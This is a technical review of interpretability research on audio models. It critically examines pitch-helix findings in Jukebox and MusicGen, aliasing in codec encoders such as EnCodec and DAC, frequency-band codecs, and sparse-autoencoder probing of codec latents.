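
That threshold is too low. Random points jump around from one semitone to the next, whereas almost any network will give similar activations to notes with similar frequencies, so the 36 points form a smooth curve. A helix fits such a curve better than it fits random points, even if the curve has nothing to do with octaves. For example, pure tones scored 0.619 in Jukebox, well above the threshold, yet Yagi and colleagues conclude that pure tones do not form a helix. Compared with 0.619, the average score for Jukebox is still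 high, but the ocarina's is only slightly higher.

The random points also don't test the effect of training, since they never pass through a network. That test would require running the same codes through a copy of the transformer with random weights.

A high score does not require the pattern to repeat every octave, because the fit allowed anything from 4 to 12 semitones per turn. The clean electric guitar made two turns per octave in Jukebox, which puts C and F♯ at the same angle. The score also depends on scale, because halving all the coordinates would quadruple it, and the paper does not describe rescaling each set of points to the same spread.

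### A learned category or shared harmonics?

The helix could mean that the generators have learned note names as a musical category, or it could come from the sounds themselves. Every harmonic of a 440 Hz note is also a harmonic of a 220 Hz note, whereas a note a semitone above 220 Hz shares none of the 220 Hz note's lower harmonics. A representation that preserved only spectral similarity would therefore tend to place notes an octave apart close together.

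A pitch helix can appear without any neural network. In *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch*, Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) divided the spectra of 1,212 recorded notes into 72 frequency bands over three octaves. They measured how strongly each pair of bands correlated in loudness across notes, linked each band to its three closest matches, and arranged the bands in three dimensions so that distances followed the links. The bands formed a nearly perfect helix with one turn per octave. The trumpet, which has strong upper harmonics, gave a clear helix on its own. The harp, which has little energy at twice the fundamental, gave a straight line, and city noise showed no octave pattern. The points are frequency bands, not notes, but the experiment shows that shared harmonics can be enough to produce a helix.

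Helicality was also first used on spectra. Sridhar and Lostanlen (2020) introduced it in *Helicality* to score this kind of arrangement, and obtained 0.54 for instrument notes, 0.30 for speech and 0.28 for drums. The trumpet scored only 0.34, so the score can disagree with a visual judgement of the arrangement. These values are not comparable with those for Jukebox because the points were placed using different methods.

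Yagi and colleagues provide the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. They synthesised tones using 137 combinations of components and loudness patterns, including some components below the named pitch. The table gives the five highest and five lowest scores in Jukebox. The third column, derived from the list of components, shows how many of a note's components also occur in the note an octave higher.

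| Components, as multiples of the named pitch | Loudness away from the named pitch | Shared with the octave above | Helicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8 | Falling | 4 of 5 | 7.744 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8 | Falling | 5 of 6 | 7.688 |
| 1/2, 1, 2 | Equal | 2 of 3 | 6.906 |
| 1/2, 1, 2 | Falling | 2 of 3 | 6.469 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, 8 | Equal | 5 of 6 | 5.097 |
| 1 (pure tone) | – | 0 of 1 | 0.619 |
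| 1, 6, 8 | Equal | 0 of 3 | 0.594 |
| 1, 6, 8 | Falling | 0 of 3 | 0.593 |
| 1, 7 | Falling | 0 of 2 | 0.589 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Falling | 0 of 3 | 0.583 |

All the high-scoring tones share most of their components with the octave above, and the low-scoring ones share none. A regression over all 137 conditions was consistent with this, as components at 2, 4 and 8 times the pitch, or at a half or a quarter of it, tended to raise the score, and the others generally lowered it. MusicGen ranked the conditions similarly (r = 0.78), as expected if the pattern comes from the sounds.

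Yagi and colleagues see these results as consistent with octave equivalence in human hearing. But a network with a category for the note A should place pure tones of 220 and 440 Hz at the same angle, since both are an A, and Jukebox apparently does not. Pure tones are rare in recorded music, so the network may handle them badly. However, the ocarina, a real instrument whose sound is close to a pure tone, also scored low.

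The main evidence that the transformer contributes to the helix is that average Helicality in Jukebox peaked in the deeper layers. If the transformer only passed on spectral similarity from the codec, the early layers should show the helix at least as clearly. The transformer probably sharpens the pattern, although layers with random weights might do so too. Yagi and colleagues leave open whether the helix originates in the transformer or earlier. Fitting helices to the spectrograms, the codec's output and the activations of an untrained transformer would do much to settle the question.

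Probes do not settle the question either. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, a probe on Jukebox correctly identified 95.1% of notes, compared with 95.4% for a probe on a chromagram (the energy in each pitch class).

Shared harmonics seem to explain most of the helix better than a learned category does. The case for a learned category would be stronger if one helix fitted several instruments. Yagi and colleagues fitted each instrument separately, choosing the best layer and dimensions for each, so the organ and guitar helices may lie in unrelated directions. The pitch-trained networks passed a similar test, since their deeper units responded to the same fundamental across different sets of harmonics.

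### Does the generator use the helix?

Yagi and colleagues only recorded activations, so their results cannot show that the generators use the helix to produce music. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) ran the closest intervention in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*. They trained a probe for each note name on MusicGen's activations, found the direction in which the probe's output changes most, and added that direction to the activations while the model generated music. The target note had the most energy in 18.5% of clips at the weakest steering setting and 66.5% at the strongest, compared with 36.0% when they asked for the note in the text prompt without steering.

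The targets covered all 12 note names, so a disturbance that changed the music at random would have scored about 8%. MusicGen's output clearly depends on these directions. But each note name had its own direction, and the experiment did not require the 12 directions to form a circle. The check also ignored octaves, so it could not detect a change in pitch height.

One could test the helix by moving activations along the fitted shape. Rotating them 30 degrees around the axis should shift the generated note's name up one semitone, for example from C to C♯, and twelve of these rotations should return it to C. Moving them along the axis by the height of one full turn of the helix should change the octave but keep the name. Random rotations of the same size in other dimensions would be the control.

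## Frequency structure in the EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio encoders

The transformers in Jukebox and MusicGen receive music only after a convolutional encoder has compressed it, so they cannot recover anything the encoder has lost. Cosme-Clifford (2026) argues in *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* that such encoders lose or entangle much of the frequency structure that makes up pitch and timbre.

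Cosme-Clifford treats a sound as a sum of components, each oscillating in a narrow band around its own frequency. In a musical note, these are mostly the harmonics. Cosme-Clifford claims that striding merges some components so completely that no later part of the system can tell them apart. Components that aren't merged may still be too close together for any learned filter to isolate one. According to Cosme-Clifford, a designer can calculate both effects from the architecture before training.

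The experiments cover three encoders. The first is the 48 kHz version of EnCodec, which has the same layers as the 24 kHz version but produces twice as many latent steps per second. The second is DAC, a codec that Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues introduced in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023). The third belongs to the text-to-audio generator described in *Stable Audio Open* (2024).

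| Encoder | Input | Total stride | Latent steps per second | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 48 kHz, stereo | 320 | 150 | 128 |
| DAC | 44.1 kHz, mono | 512 | 86.13 | 1,024 |
| Stable Audio | 44.1 kHz, stereo | 2,048 | 21.53 | 64 |

### How harmonics fold together

A strided convolution keeps only some of the values that an ordinary convolution would produce. If one oscillation completes exactly one more cycle than another between each kept value and the next, the kept values are the same for both. At a latent rate of fs steps per second, the frequencies f, f + fs and f + 2fs therefore all produce the same latent oscillation, which is what aliasing means. Cosme-Clifford describes it with the map

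φ(f) = f mod fs

which subtracts fs from f as many times as it fits and keeps the remainder. Components with the same remainder form an alias class. If n components fall into q distinct classes, the collapse rate is (n − q)/n.

The table follows ten harmonics of a 100 Hz note through this map.

| Harmonic (Hz) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
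| EnCodec, fs = 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| DAC, fs = 86.13 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 55.5 | 69.3 | 83.2 | 10.9 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 52.5 |

The ten harmonics fall into three classes at EnCodec's latent rate (a collapse rate of 0.7) and ten classes at DAC's (a collapse rate of 0). The number of classes depends on the ratio of the fundamental to the latent rate. If this ratio is p/r in lowest terms, the remainders repeat every r harmonics, so there are at most r classes. The ratio is 2/3 for EnCodec and 512/441 for DAC, so at DAC's rate the first 441 harmonics all have different remainders.

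The map understates the merging because latent channels hold real numbers. Sampled 150 times a second, a cosine at 100 Hz has the same values as one at 50 Hz, so frequencies also fold around half the latent rate. This folding reduces EnCodec's three classes to two and raises the collapse rate to 0.8. DAC's ten harmonics remain distinct, though some end up only 2.9 Hz apart.

A fundamental of 100 Hz is also an unusually bad case for EnCodec. The ratio for a 220 Hz note is 22/15, so its first ten harmonics have ten different remainders, or seven after folding around half the rate. Most notes of the equal-tempered scale have irrational ratios, so their remainders never repeat exactly. Cosme-Clifford considers this kind of merging impossible to repair after training and recommends sampling rates such as 44.1 kHz over 24 or 48 kHz, whose many factors make simple ratios more common.

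### Counting peaks for 643 signals

To test the map, Cosme-Clifford synthesised 643 signals with known components. Some were exactly harmonic, some slightly detuned, some stretched like the partials of a stiff string, and some were mixtures. Cosme-Clifford ran each signal through the three encoders, then took a Fourier transform of every latent channel over time to find the frequencies at which it oscillated. The number of distinct peaks gave an observed collapse rate.

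Observed collapse averaged 34.9% for EnCodec (predicted 31.1%), 31.2% for DAC (predicted 28.0%) and 32.0% for Stable Audio (predicted 28.6%). Across signals, predicted and observed rates correlated at about 0.99 for all three encoders.

This is convincing evidence that the encoders alias and have not learned to filter out high frequencies before each stride, but it shows little about what else they have learned. If the input repeats 100 times a second, a stack of convolutions and nonlinearities can produce only multiples of 100 Hz, and striding folds those multiples in the same way whatever the weights are. An untrained copy should therefore pass the test about as well. Cosme-Clifford likewise stresses that the collapse rate does not depend on the learned weights, which makes it an artefact of the architecture.

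The averages also depend heavily on the choice of signals. For one group, Cosme-Clifford set the fundamental to a simple fraction of the latent rate, such as 1/2 or 3/5, which guarantees repeats once there are enough harmonics. The listed combinations of fractions and harmonic counts make up 343 of the 643 signals. With folding around half the rate included, the average predicted collapse for these signals is about 0.50. By this calculation, they would account for 0.26 of DAC's overall prediction of 0.28, and the other 300 signals would average only about 0.03. For Stable Audio, the fundamentals in this group are all below 21.5 Hz, lower than the lowest note on a piano. The 31–35% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much collapse occurs in ordinary music.

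### The same frequency in different channels

The more serious problem is the inference that components with the same latent frequency are indistinguishable. That would follow if the latent had one channel, but with many channels the encoder can put the components in different ones.

An encoder with a stride of 2 and two channels is enough to show this. Its first channel is half the sum of each pair of samples, and its second is half their difference. The constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 1 in the first channel and 0 in the second. The alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Both latents are constant over time, so both signals belong to the 0 Hz class, and the collapse rate for the pair is 0.5. Yet the channel values easily distinguish the two signals, and adding and subtracting the channels recovers any input exactly.

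The same reasoning applies to the harmonics at 100 and 400 Hz in EnCodec, which share a latent frequency. Suppose for simplicity that the encoder is linear. The latent oscillation is then a·u + b·w, where a and b are the strengths of the two harmonics, and u and w give the strength and timing of each of the 128 channels' responses to them. A decoder would have to use the pattern across channels to separate the harmonics, and it can solve for a and b unless u and w are proportional.

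Signal-processing researchers have studied such arrangements since the 1980s under the name of filter banks. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, show that the linear part of a strided convolutional layer is a filter bank, and they give the condition under which it loses nothing. There must be positive constants A and B such that, for every input x with output Θx,

A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

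The left-hand inequality means that only silence produces zero output. A filter bank can meet this condition even if every channel aliases, but aliasing can push A and B further apart. When A is much smaller than B, the layer shrinks some differences between sounds so much that slight noise can hide them.

A linear layer can meet the condition for all inputs only if it outputs at least as many numbers as it receives. DAC's encoder outputs 1,024 numbers for every 512 samples, so its overall shape allows this. Counting both stereo channels, EnCodec outputs 128 numbers for every 640 samples and Stable Audio outputs 64 for every 4,096, so a linear encoder of either shape would have to discard something. But training influences what it discards, and it would not necessarily discard two harmonics with the same remainder.

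The most direct way to check whether the harmonics survive is to decode the latent. In *HARP*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) passed 500 synthetic tones, each with 20 overtones and a fundamental between 50 and 200 Hz, through a DAC they had trained. At DAC's latent rate, that many components fold into a range of 43 Hz, about 2 Hz apart on average. The decoded overtones still had an amplitude error of only 1.9 decibels and a phase coherence of 0.967, where 1 is presumably perfect. When each harmonic started at its own random phase, so that the decoder could not infer one phase from another, coherence was 0.987 and the amplitude error was 3.4 decibels. The latent must therefore keep a good deal of information about individual harmonics even when they are crowded in latent frequency.

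Yang and colleagues did not select tones whose harmonics coincide exactly, so their result isn't quite a test of collapse. A simple test would be to encode the 100 Hz note with EnCodec, make only its 400 Hz harmonic louder, and check whether the decoded note changes at 400 Hz and not at 100 Hz.

Lowering the latent rate is another check, because it crowds the components even more. In *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs*, Gichamba and Busogi (2026) trained versions of DAC on speech with latent rates from 100 Hz down to 1.6 Hz, then measured a speech recogniser's word error rate on the decoded speech. The sudden failure reported earlier at 6.25 Hz came from training on fixed-length clips, which contained only two latent steps at that rate. With 19 steps in every clip, the word error rate rose smoothly, from 5.0% at 100 Hz to 7.2% at 12.5 Hz, 15.4% at 6.25 Hz and 63.2%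 at 1.6 Hz.

At a latent rate of 12.5 Hz, all the harmonics of a voice fold into a range of 6.25 Hz, and most words remain intelligible. This is only weak evidence about pitch, since listeners can understand whispered speech, which has no harmonics. The bitrate also fell with the latent rate, so we can't separate the effects of aliasing from ordinary compression loss. Still, there is no sign of a threshold below which folding suddenly destroys the signal.

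The collapse rate is most useful as a warning against looking only at how fast a latent oscillates, which confuses components that share a class. Notes of 100 and 200 Hz produce the same three remainders at EnCodec's rate, so their pitch must show in which channels are active. Paek and colleagues read across channels with probes on codec latents and got pitch accuracies of 75% to 87%.

### How narrow are the filters?

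The second claim concerns frequency resolution. As with first-layer filters, the smallest frequency separation a filter can resolve is about fs/R, where R is the number of samples the filter covers and fs is here the sampling rate of those samples. Cosme-Clifford sets R to the receptive field of the whole encoder, so fs/R is the finest resolution any latent channel could have.

To see how close the channels come to this limit, Cosme-Clifford played each encoder 300 pure tones, recorded each channel's average squared activation, and measured the width of its peak at half height. The measurement included only channels with a single dominant peak. According to the published figures, the narrowest peaks were 10 times wider than the limit in EnCodec, 35 times in DAC and 31 times in Stable Audio.

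The published formula, which calculates R from kernel sizes and strides in the usual way, does not produce these ratios. The fourth column below shows the limits it gives for the kernels, dilations and strides that Cosme-Clifford lists.

| Encoder | Narrowest channel (Hz) | Width predicted from architecture (Hz) | fs/R from the listed layers (Hz) | Published ratio | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
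| EnCodec | 14.16 | 16.03 | 17.7 | 10 | 0.8 |
| DAC | 8.30 | 8.25 | 5.5 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Stable Audio | 1.47 | 2.06 | 1.4 | 31 | 1.1 |

By this calculation, the best channels are close to the limit. EnCodec's is slightly below it, which is possible because fs/R is only approximate and EnCodec's LSTM extends the receptive field beyond the convolutions. Leaving the strides out of R and dividing the latent rate by the result gives about 35 for DAC and 30 for Stable Audio. These are close to the published ratios, so this error may explain them, though it does not reproduce EnCodec's ratio. Unless the published ratios depend on layers missing from the list, they are weak evidence that the encoders waste available resolution.

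The predicted widths are more accurate. Cosme-Clifford replaced every convolution with a smooth, bell-shaped filter of the same length and calculated the combined filter's width. The predictions are within 2 Hz of the measured widths, although for Stable Audio this is a 40% error. If filter length and stride mostly determine the width, untrained copies of the encoders should have equally narrow channels, which would be easy to test as a control.

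The choice of tones is also a problem. They ran from 1 Hz to half the latent rate, so the highest was 75 Hz for EnCodec, 43 Hz for DAC and 10.8 Hz for Stable Audio. People cannot hear pure tones below about 20 Hz, so every tone in the Stable Audio test was inaudible. These measurements could not show whether a channel responds strongly to 440 Hz but weakly to 466 Hz, a semitone higher. Cosme-Clifford describes 825 of DAC's 1,024 channels as responding to broad or multiple frequency ranges, but a sweep of the audible range could give a different count.

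The fs/R limit applies to separating two components that sound together. A network can locate a single peak, or a whole harmonic series, much more precisely than the width of its filters. For example, the pitch-trained networks of Saddler and colleagues received only 50 milliseconds of sound, which puts fs/R at 20 Hz, yet their median error was equivalent to less than 2.2 Hz on a 220 Hz note.

### Rewriting the latent as frequencies

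Cosme-Clifford also proposes a remedy for poor separation, Gabor Latent Refactorization. It leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged and adds a fixed analysis stage between them:

1. Rescale each latent channel to zero mean and unit variance over time.
2. Run a bank of Gabor filters, the type that LEAF uses, along each channel. For DAC their centres are 3 Hz apart and each covers 41 latent steps, about half a second.
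3. For each channel, fit a weighted sum that rebuilds the original latent from the filter outputs. The weights come from ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalises large weights, on 1,000 synthetic notes with four harmonics each.

A user could then change the output of one filter, which corresponds to one range of latent frequencies, and convert the result back into a latent for the decoder.

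The rebuilt latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97 or 0.98 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. This indicates that the filter bank discards little, which is necessary for editing. Cosme-Clifford concludes that the encoder organises its representation approximately linearly with respect to frequency, but the fit is not evidence about what the encoder learned in training, because the Gabor coefficients are a linear function of the rescaled latent. If the filters cover the range of possible latent frequencies reasonably well, a linear map can recover the latent from the coefficients whatever it contains, just as an inverse Fourier transform recovers any signal. Random noise in place of the latent should give a similar result.

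The added filters also account for the gain in frequency resolution. They average over a longer stretch of time, so the narrowest response shrank from 14.16 to 6.93 Hz for EnCodec and from 8.30 to 4.64 Hz for DAC. The longer averaging also makes them less precise about when a sound occurs. For Stable Audio, the narrowest response instead widened from 1.47 to 2.12 Hz.

Cosme-Clifford nevertheless reports an improvement for all three encoders, from 10–35 times the limit to about 1.5–3 times. But the limit changed between the two measurements. After the refactorization, it is the latent rate divided by the length of the Gabor filter, which is 1.43 Hz for Stable Audio. Stable Audio's ratio therefore fell from 31 to 1.48 even though its response became wider.

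### Replacing one note in a chord

The result that looks strongest is about control over single notes. Cosme-Clifford used pairs of chords that differed by one note, such as an F♯ in place of an E. In DAC's Gabor space, a trial counted as correct if energy fell in the filter nearest the original note's latent frequency and rose in the filter nearest the new note's. All 200 trials were correct. In the original latent, the comparison used the five channels that responded most to each note on its own, and 60 of 200 trials were correct.

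Cosme-Clifford synthesised both chords from pure tones, encoded them and compared the encodings. The trials therefore show that the change is visible in the latent, but they did not test whether editing the latent can produce it. The chords also excluded any other component within two filters of the E or the F♯. A filter bank can hardly fail under those conditions, because the aliasing map gives the position of each note and no other component is nearby. The same measurement would probably succeed on an untrained encoder too.

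The five-channel baseline is weak. It uses at most ten channels and discards the timing of their oscillations, whereas each Gabor filter's energy combines information from all 1,024 channels and their timing. The baseline also selects channels by how strongly they respond to a note, so it favours channels that respond strongly to everything. A fairer baseline would select channels that respond differently to E and F♯ in a separate set of chords.

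A linear probe can subtract one channel from another to cancel what they share, so a linear combination of broadly responsive channels does not always remain contaminated by other notes. Cosme-Clifford argues that it does, and that a more sophisticated baseline would therefore also fail, but did not test a linear probe. A plain Fourier transform of the latent would be another useful baseline, because it would show whether the Gabor filters add anything beyond latent frequency.

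The chance level also needs correcting, from 50% to 25%, because a correct trial requires two changes in the right direction and independent guesses would get both right only 25% of the time. Cosme-Clifford compares the baseline's 30% with 50% and takes the shortfall as a sign that the other notes actively interfere, but the baseline's confidence interval, 24% to 37%, includes 25%.

The pattern of change from E to F♯ was more consistent across chords in the Gabor space than in the original latent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.61. This supports a modest version of the claim, that a frequency axis is a convenient way to describe small changes to simple chords, whether or not the encoder learned anything corresponding to it.

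### What the string recordings test

For real sounds, Cosme-Clifford used 48 recordings of acoustic string instruments, one per pitch, and formed 1,037 pairs at least three semitones apart. Cosme-Clifford encoded both recordings of each pair with DAC, mixed the two latents in gradually changing proportions, decoded every mixture and measured the energy around each note's fundamental. Pitch moved in the correct direction in 1,009 pairs (97.3%).

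The score, however, depends only on the two ends of the path, which are the encoded source recording and the encoded target recording. A pair counted as correct if the source note had less energy at the end than at the beginning and the target note had more. The score therefore mainly measures whether DAC can reproduce two notes, which it is designed to do. The procedure does not use the Gabor coefficients.

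Cosme-Clifford links the result to the refactorization by noting that larger intervals did better, as expected if they span more Gabor filters. But the success rates did not rise steadily with interval size. They were 96% for 3–5 semitones, 98% for 6–11, 96% for 12–23 and 99% for two octaves or more. Of the 28 failures, 15 were in the 12–23 group and five were in the 3–5 group. Shared harmonics are a more likely cause of the failures. For example, when the target is an octave below the source, its second harmonic puts energy where the source's fundamental was.

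Aliasing also scrambles the order of the notes, so a larger interval does not have to span more filters. At DAC's latent rate, middle C (261.6 Hz) aliases to 3.2 Hz and the F above it to 4.7 Hz, while C♯, only a semitone above middle C, aliases to 18.8 Hz.

A real test of control would change the Gabor coefficients for one harmonic, convert them back, decode the result and check that only that harmonic had changed. Random changes of the same size would serve as the baseline. In *Latent Fourier Transform*, Wang and Huang (2026) made similar but larger edits, keeping some ranges of latent frequency and removing others. They found that these edits failed to produce coherent audio when applied to the latents of DAC and RAVE, which were not trained for them.

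Their work gives another reason why latent frequencies are hard to interpret. Wang and Huang treat a latent frequency as a musical timescale, with slow oscillations for chord changes and fast ones for trills. In DAC, a latent oscillation at 5 Hz could come from a folded harmonic or from a player repeating a note five times a second, and a Gabor filter at 5 Hz would respond to both.

Wang and Huang made the edits work by training a new autoencoder while randomly removing latent frequencies, so its decoder learned to handle the missing frequencies. *Re-Bottleneck* (2025) describes a method that takes less compute, which keeps the original codec and trains a small second autoencoder inside its latent. The second autoencoder learns a new arrangement of the latent, whereas the Gabor method fixes one in advance, and users can choose training losses that encourage the structure they want.

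### Codecs with built-in frequency bands

Some designers build frequency structure into the codec, so a researcher knows before training roughly which frequencies a given code describes. This is similar to the band-pass filters of SincNet and LEAF, neither of which Cosme-Clifford tested.

*Soft Disentanglement in Frequency Bands for Neural Audio Codecs* (Giniès, Bie et al., 2025) joins two DAC-style codecs. The first works at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so it cannot represent anything above 8 kHz. The second works at 32 kHz and encodes what the first missed. It mostly handles the range from 8 to 16 kHz but may also correct errors at lower frequencies, which is why the researchers call the separation soft. The second codec's output alone matched the original better above 8 kHz (a signal-to-distortion ratio of 5.85 decibels) than below it (3.80 decibels). The lower score is still substantial,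 so the second set of codes also represents frequencies below 8 kHz.

Separating the bands did not harm sound quality. Thirteen listeners rated the full output 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for a DAC that Giniès and colleagues had retrained on the same music at the same bitrate. That bitrate was low, and the advantage may not hold at higher ones.

*BSCodec* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates the bands completely. One version splits the sound at 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 kHz and gives each of the five bands its own encoder, codebook and decoder. On songs with vocals, this version scored 4.38 on an automated measure of perceived quality, against 4.10 for a comparable DAC. It did worse on perceptual measures of speech, so Wang and colleagues turned to fewer, wider bands.

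Completely separating frequency bands makes it harder to rebuild a note whose harmonics lie in different bands. Yang and colleagues tested a version of BSCodec with band boundaries at 1, 4 and 10 kHz on synthetic tones. Each of its decoders works without information from the other bands. When the harmonics had random phases, BSCodec had an amplitude error of 8.9 decibels and a phase coherence of 0.831, compared with 3.4 decibels and 0.987 for DAC. DAC's single latent is harder to interpret, but it preserves the relations between harmonics better.

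Yang and colleagues designed HARP to get both advantages by changing only the training. DAC compresses each latent vector in nine stages. The first stage picks the closest entry in a codebook, and each later stage picks the closest match to the remaining error. HARP adds a loss that pushes the first three stages towards frequencies below 1 kHz, the next two towards 1–4 kHz, the next two towards 4–10 kHz and the last two towards anything higher. The decoder always receives the lower bands along with the one it is learning to add.

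After training, HARP's four groups of stages had target frequencies centred at about 230 Hz, 230 Hz, 5.6 kHz and 11 kHz. The first two targets had merged, so training on the data undid part of the intended division. In an ordinary DAC, the last three groups' contributions each had an average frequency of about 600 Hz. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the HARP values are settings of the training loss and the DAC values are measurements of sound. But spectrograms of what each group adds show the same contrast, with HARP's last group active above 10 kHz and every DAC group spread over a wide frequency range.

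HARP was also slightly more accurate than DAC on music (9.22 against 8.97 decibels) and more accurate by a wider margin on speech (10.71 against 9.75). When Yang and colleagues trained it without giving the decoder the lower bands, the speech score fell to 9.3, below ordinary DAC's. Frequency labels therefore did not reduce quality here as long as the decoder could still combine the bands. The exception was the harmonics with random phases, where DAC's amplitude error was 0.6 decibels lower than HARP's.

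*HE-NAC* (2026) follows a similar plan, with separate quantisers and training targets for the core, middle and high bands. All these designs distinguish broad regions of the spectrum, not individual harmonics. BSCodec's lowest band, for instance, contains the first five harmonics of a 100 Hz note. Its encoder produces 75 latent steps per second, and at that rate the five harmonics fall into three alias classes, so a researcher would still have to compare channels to tell them apart.

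## Sparse autoencoders on codec latents

In the codecs above, a single note changes many channels, each of which responds to many frequencies. A researcher looking for pitch therefore has to find a pattern across channels, or a direction in the latent space. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels.

### More features than channels

The usual reason to look for directions comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which small networks represented more features than they had dimensions, a strategy known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space holds only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so some features have to overlap and interfere. The interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

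Suppose a latent has two channels but has to represent a string, a voice and a cymbal. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When the string plays alone, the channel values are (1, 0). Projecting this onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the string and the voice sound together, the channel values are (0.5, 0.87), and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength.

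A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover directions like these from recorded activations:

h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

Here x is the latent at one time step, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list of features h is usually much longer than x, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature activations.

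The penalty matters because different sets of activations can often reconstruct the same latent equally well. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) both rebuild the string's latent exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Lowering the string's activation to 0.95 reduces the loss further, to 0.0975, so an L1 penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. The main alternative is the top-k rule, which needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

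### Pitch, loudness and brightness in three latents

Paek and colleagues trained SAEs on the latents of two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and of the Stable Audio autoencoder. They also used Stable Audio's latent space to study the song generator DiffRhythm. Their 31 hours of audio included 11.7 hours of singing, 11.2 hours of four-part chorales, 7.8 hours of drums, and about an hour of piano and guitar. For each set of latents, they searched a grid of five SAE sizes, from 2,048 to 16,384 features, and five sparsity penalties, from 0.005 to 0.15.

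They then trained linear probes on the SAE features to predict pitch, in 66 classes a semitone apart, and loudness and timbre, in 20 classes each. Timbre here means only the spectral centroid. Accuracy was 0.75–0.87 for pitch and 0.17–0.46 for timbre. For loudness, it was 0.56–0.63 in EnCodec and 0.17–0.49 in the other two latents.

These scores do not show that the latents represent pitch better than brightness. Musicians mostly play notes near the centre of a semitone class, but loudness and brightness vary continuously, so many sounds fall near the boundary between two loudness or brightness classes. A probe that misses by one class scores the same as one that misses by ten. The pitch labels come from CREPE, which estimates only one pitch at a time. A drum hit may have no clear pitch and a four-part chord has four, so on such sounds the probe is partly learning to predict CREPE's output.

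The features were also not very sparse. In the sparsest EnCodec SAE, about 95% of the 16,384 features were zero at a typical time step, leaving roughly 800 active features to describe a latent with 128 channels. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *AudioSAE*. Their SAE on EnCodec's encoder ended up with about as many working features as the latent has channels, so they dropped EnCodec from their study.

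One possible cause is that Paek and colleagues rescale the features to a fixed size before decoding them, while their published penalty applies to the activations before rescaling. Halving all the activations would halve the penalty and leave the rescaled features unchanged, so training could reduce the penalty without making the features sparser. Rescaling may also make loudness harder to read from the features, since it removes the overall size of the feature vector.

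Codecs allow a test of SAEs that language models do not, because a codec's quantised latents have a known sparse description. EnCodec's quantiser, like DAC's, turns each latent vector into a sum of entries, one from each codebook. At 6 kilobits per second, the sum uses eight entries out of 8,192, and a researcher could test whether an SAE finds them. WavTokenizer uses a single codebook, so its quantised latent can take only as many values as the codebook has entries. The SAEs trained on it were by far the sparsest, with 99.3–99.9% of features at zero. Paek and colleagues suggest that its tokens already encode highly disentangled features, but an SAE that devoted a few features to each codebook entry would be just as sparse.

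### What the probes leave open

Paek and colleagues did not report probes on the raw latent or on an untrained encoder. The raw latent matters as a baseline because an SAE followed by a linear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of up to 16,384 units, which can extract pitch even where no weighted sum of the latent's channels could. Pitch accuracy barely changed with the SAE's sparsity, which suggests that sparsity isn't what made pitch readable.

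*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) compares SAE features with the original activations of four transformers on recordings of singing. The SAE features predicted voice attributes such as pitch and loudness about as well as the original activations, but no better. Predicting each attribute took fewer dimensions with the SAE features, though some of that reduction is automatic because an SAE with few active features must encode the same information in fewer of them.

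Comparison with an untrained encoder would test a different claim, that training the codec made pitch easier to decode. In *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model, but 84% on a randomly initialised one. Without a score for an untrained EnCodec, the score of 0.75–0.87 is weak evidence of what EnCodec learned.

### From probe weights to edited sound

The pitch probe has a list of weights for each note. To push a sound towards C5, Paek and colleagues multiply the C5 weights by a strength α, add the scaled weights to the SAE features at each time step, and rescale the sum to its usual size. The SAE's decoder turns the edited features into a latent, which the codec's decoder turns into sound.

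In their published example, Paek and colleagues edited a chorale excerpt encoded with EnCodec. They shifted it towards C5, a brighter sound and a quieter sound, at strengths of 1, 10, 20 and 30. They judged the edits from spectrograms and audio samples, and report that each mostly changed only its target. They do not report measurements of pitch, loudness or spectral centroid over a set of clips, or a comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how often the edits work.

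As the edit strength α grows, the added weights outweigh the original features, and the rescaled result approaches the same vector for every input. The decoder would then receive nearly the same latent at every time step and might produce a steady C5 tone, which would look like a successful pitch edit even though it had replaced the music. Whether a strength of 30 comes close to this depends on the size of the weights, which the paper does not give. Negative weights can also push features below zero. ReLU never outputs negative values, so the SAE's decoder never received them in training.

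Paek and colleagues also used the probes to follow DiffRhythm as it turned noise into music over 32 steps. Averaged over 500 prompts, the pitch readings settled first, around step 21, followed by those for timbre and then loudness. But the SAE and the probes were fitted to latents of real recordings, so their readings may be unreliable in the early steps, when the latent is still mostly noise.

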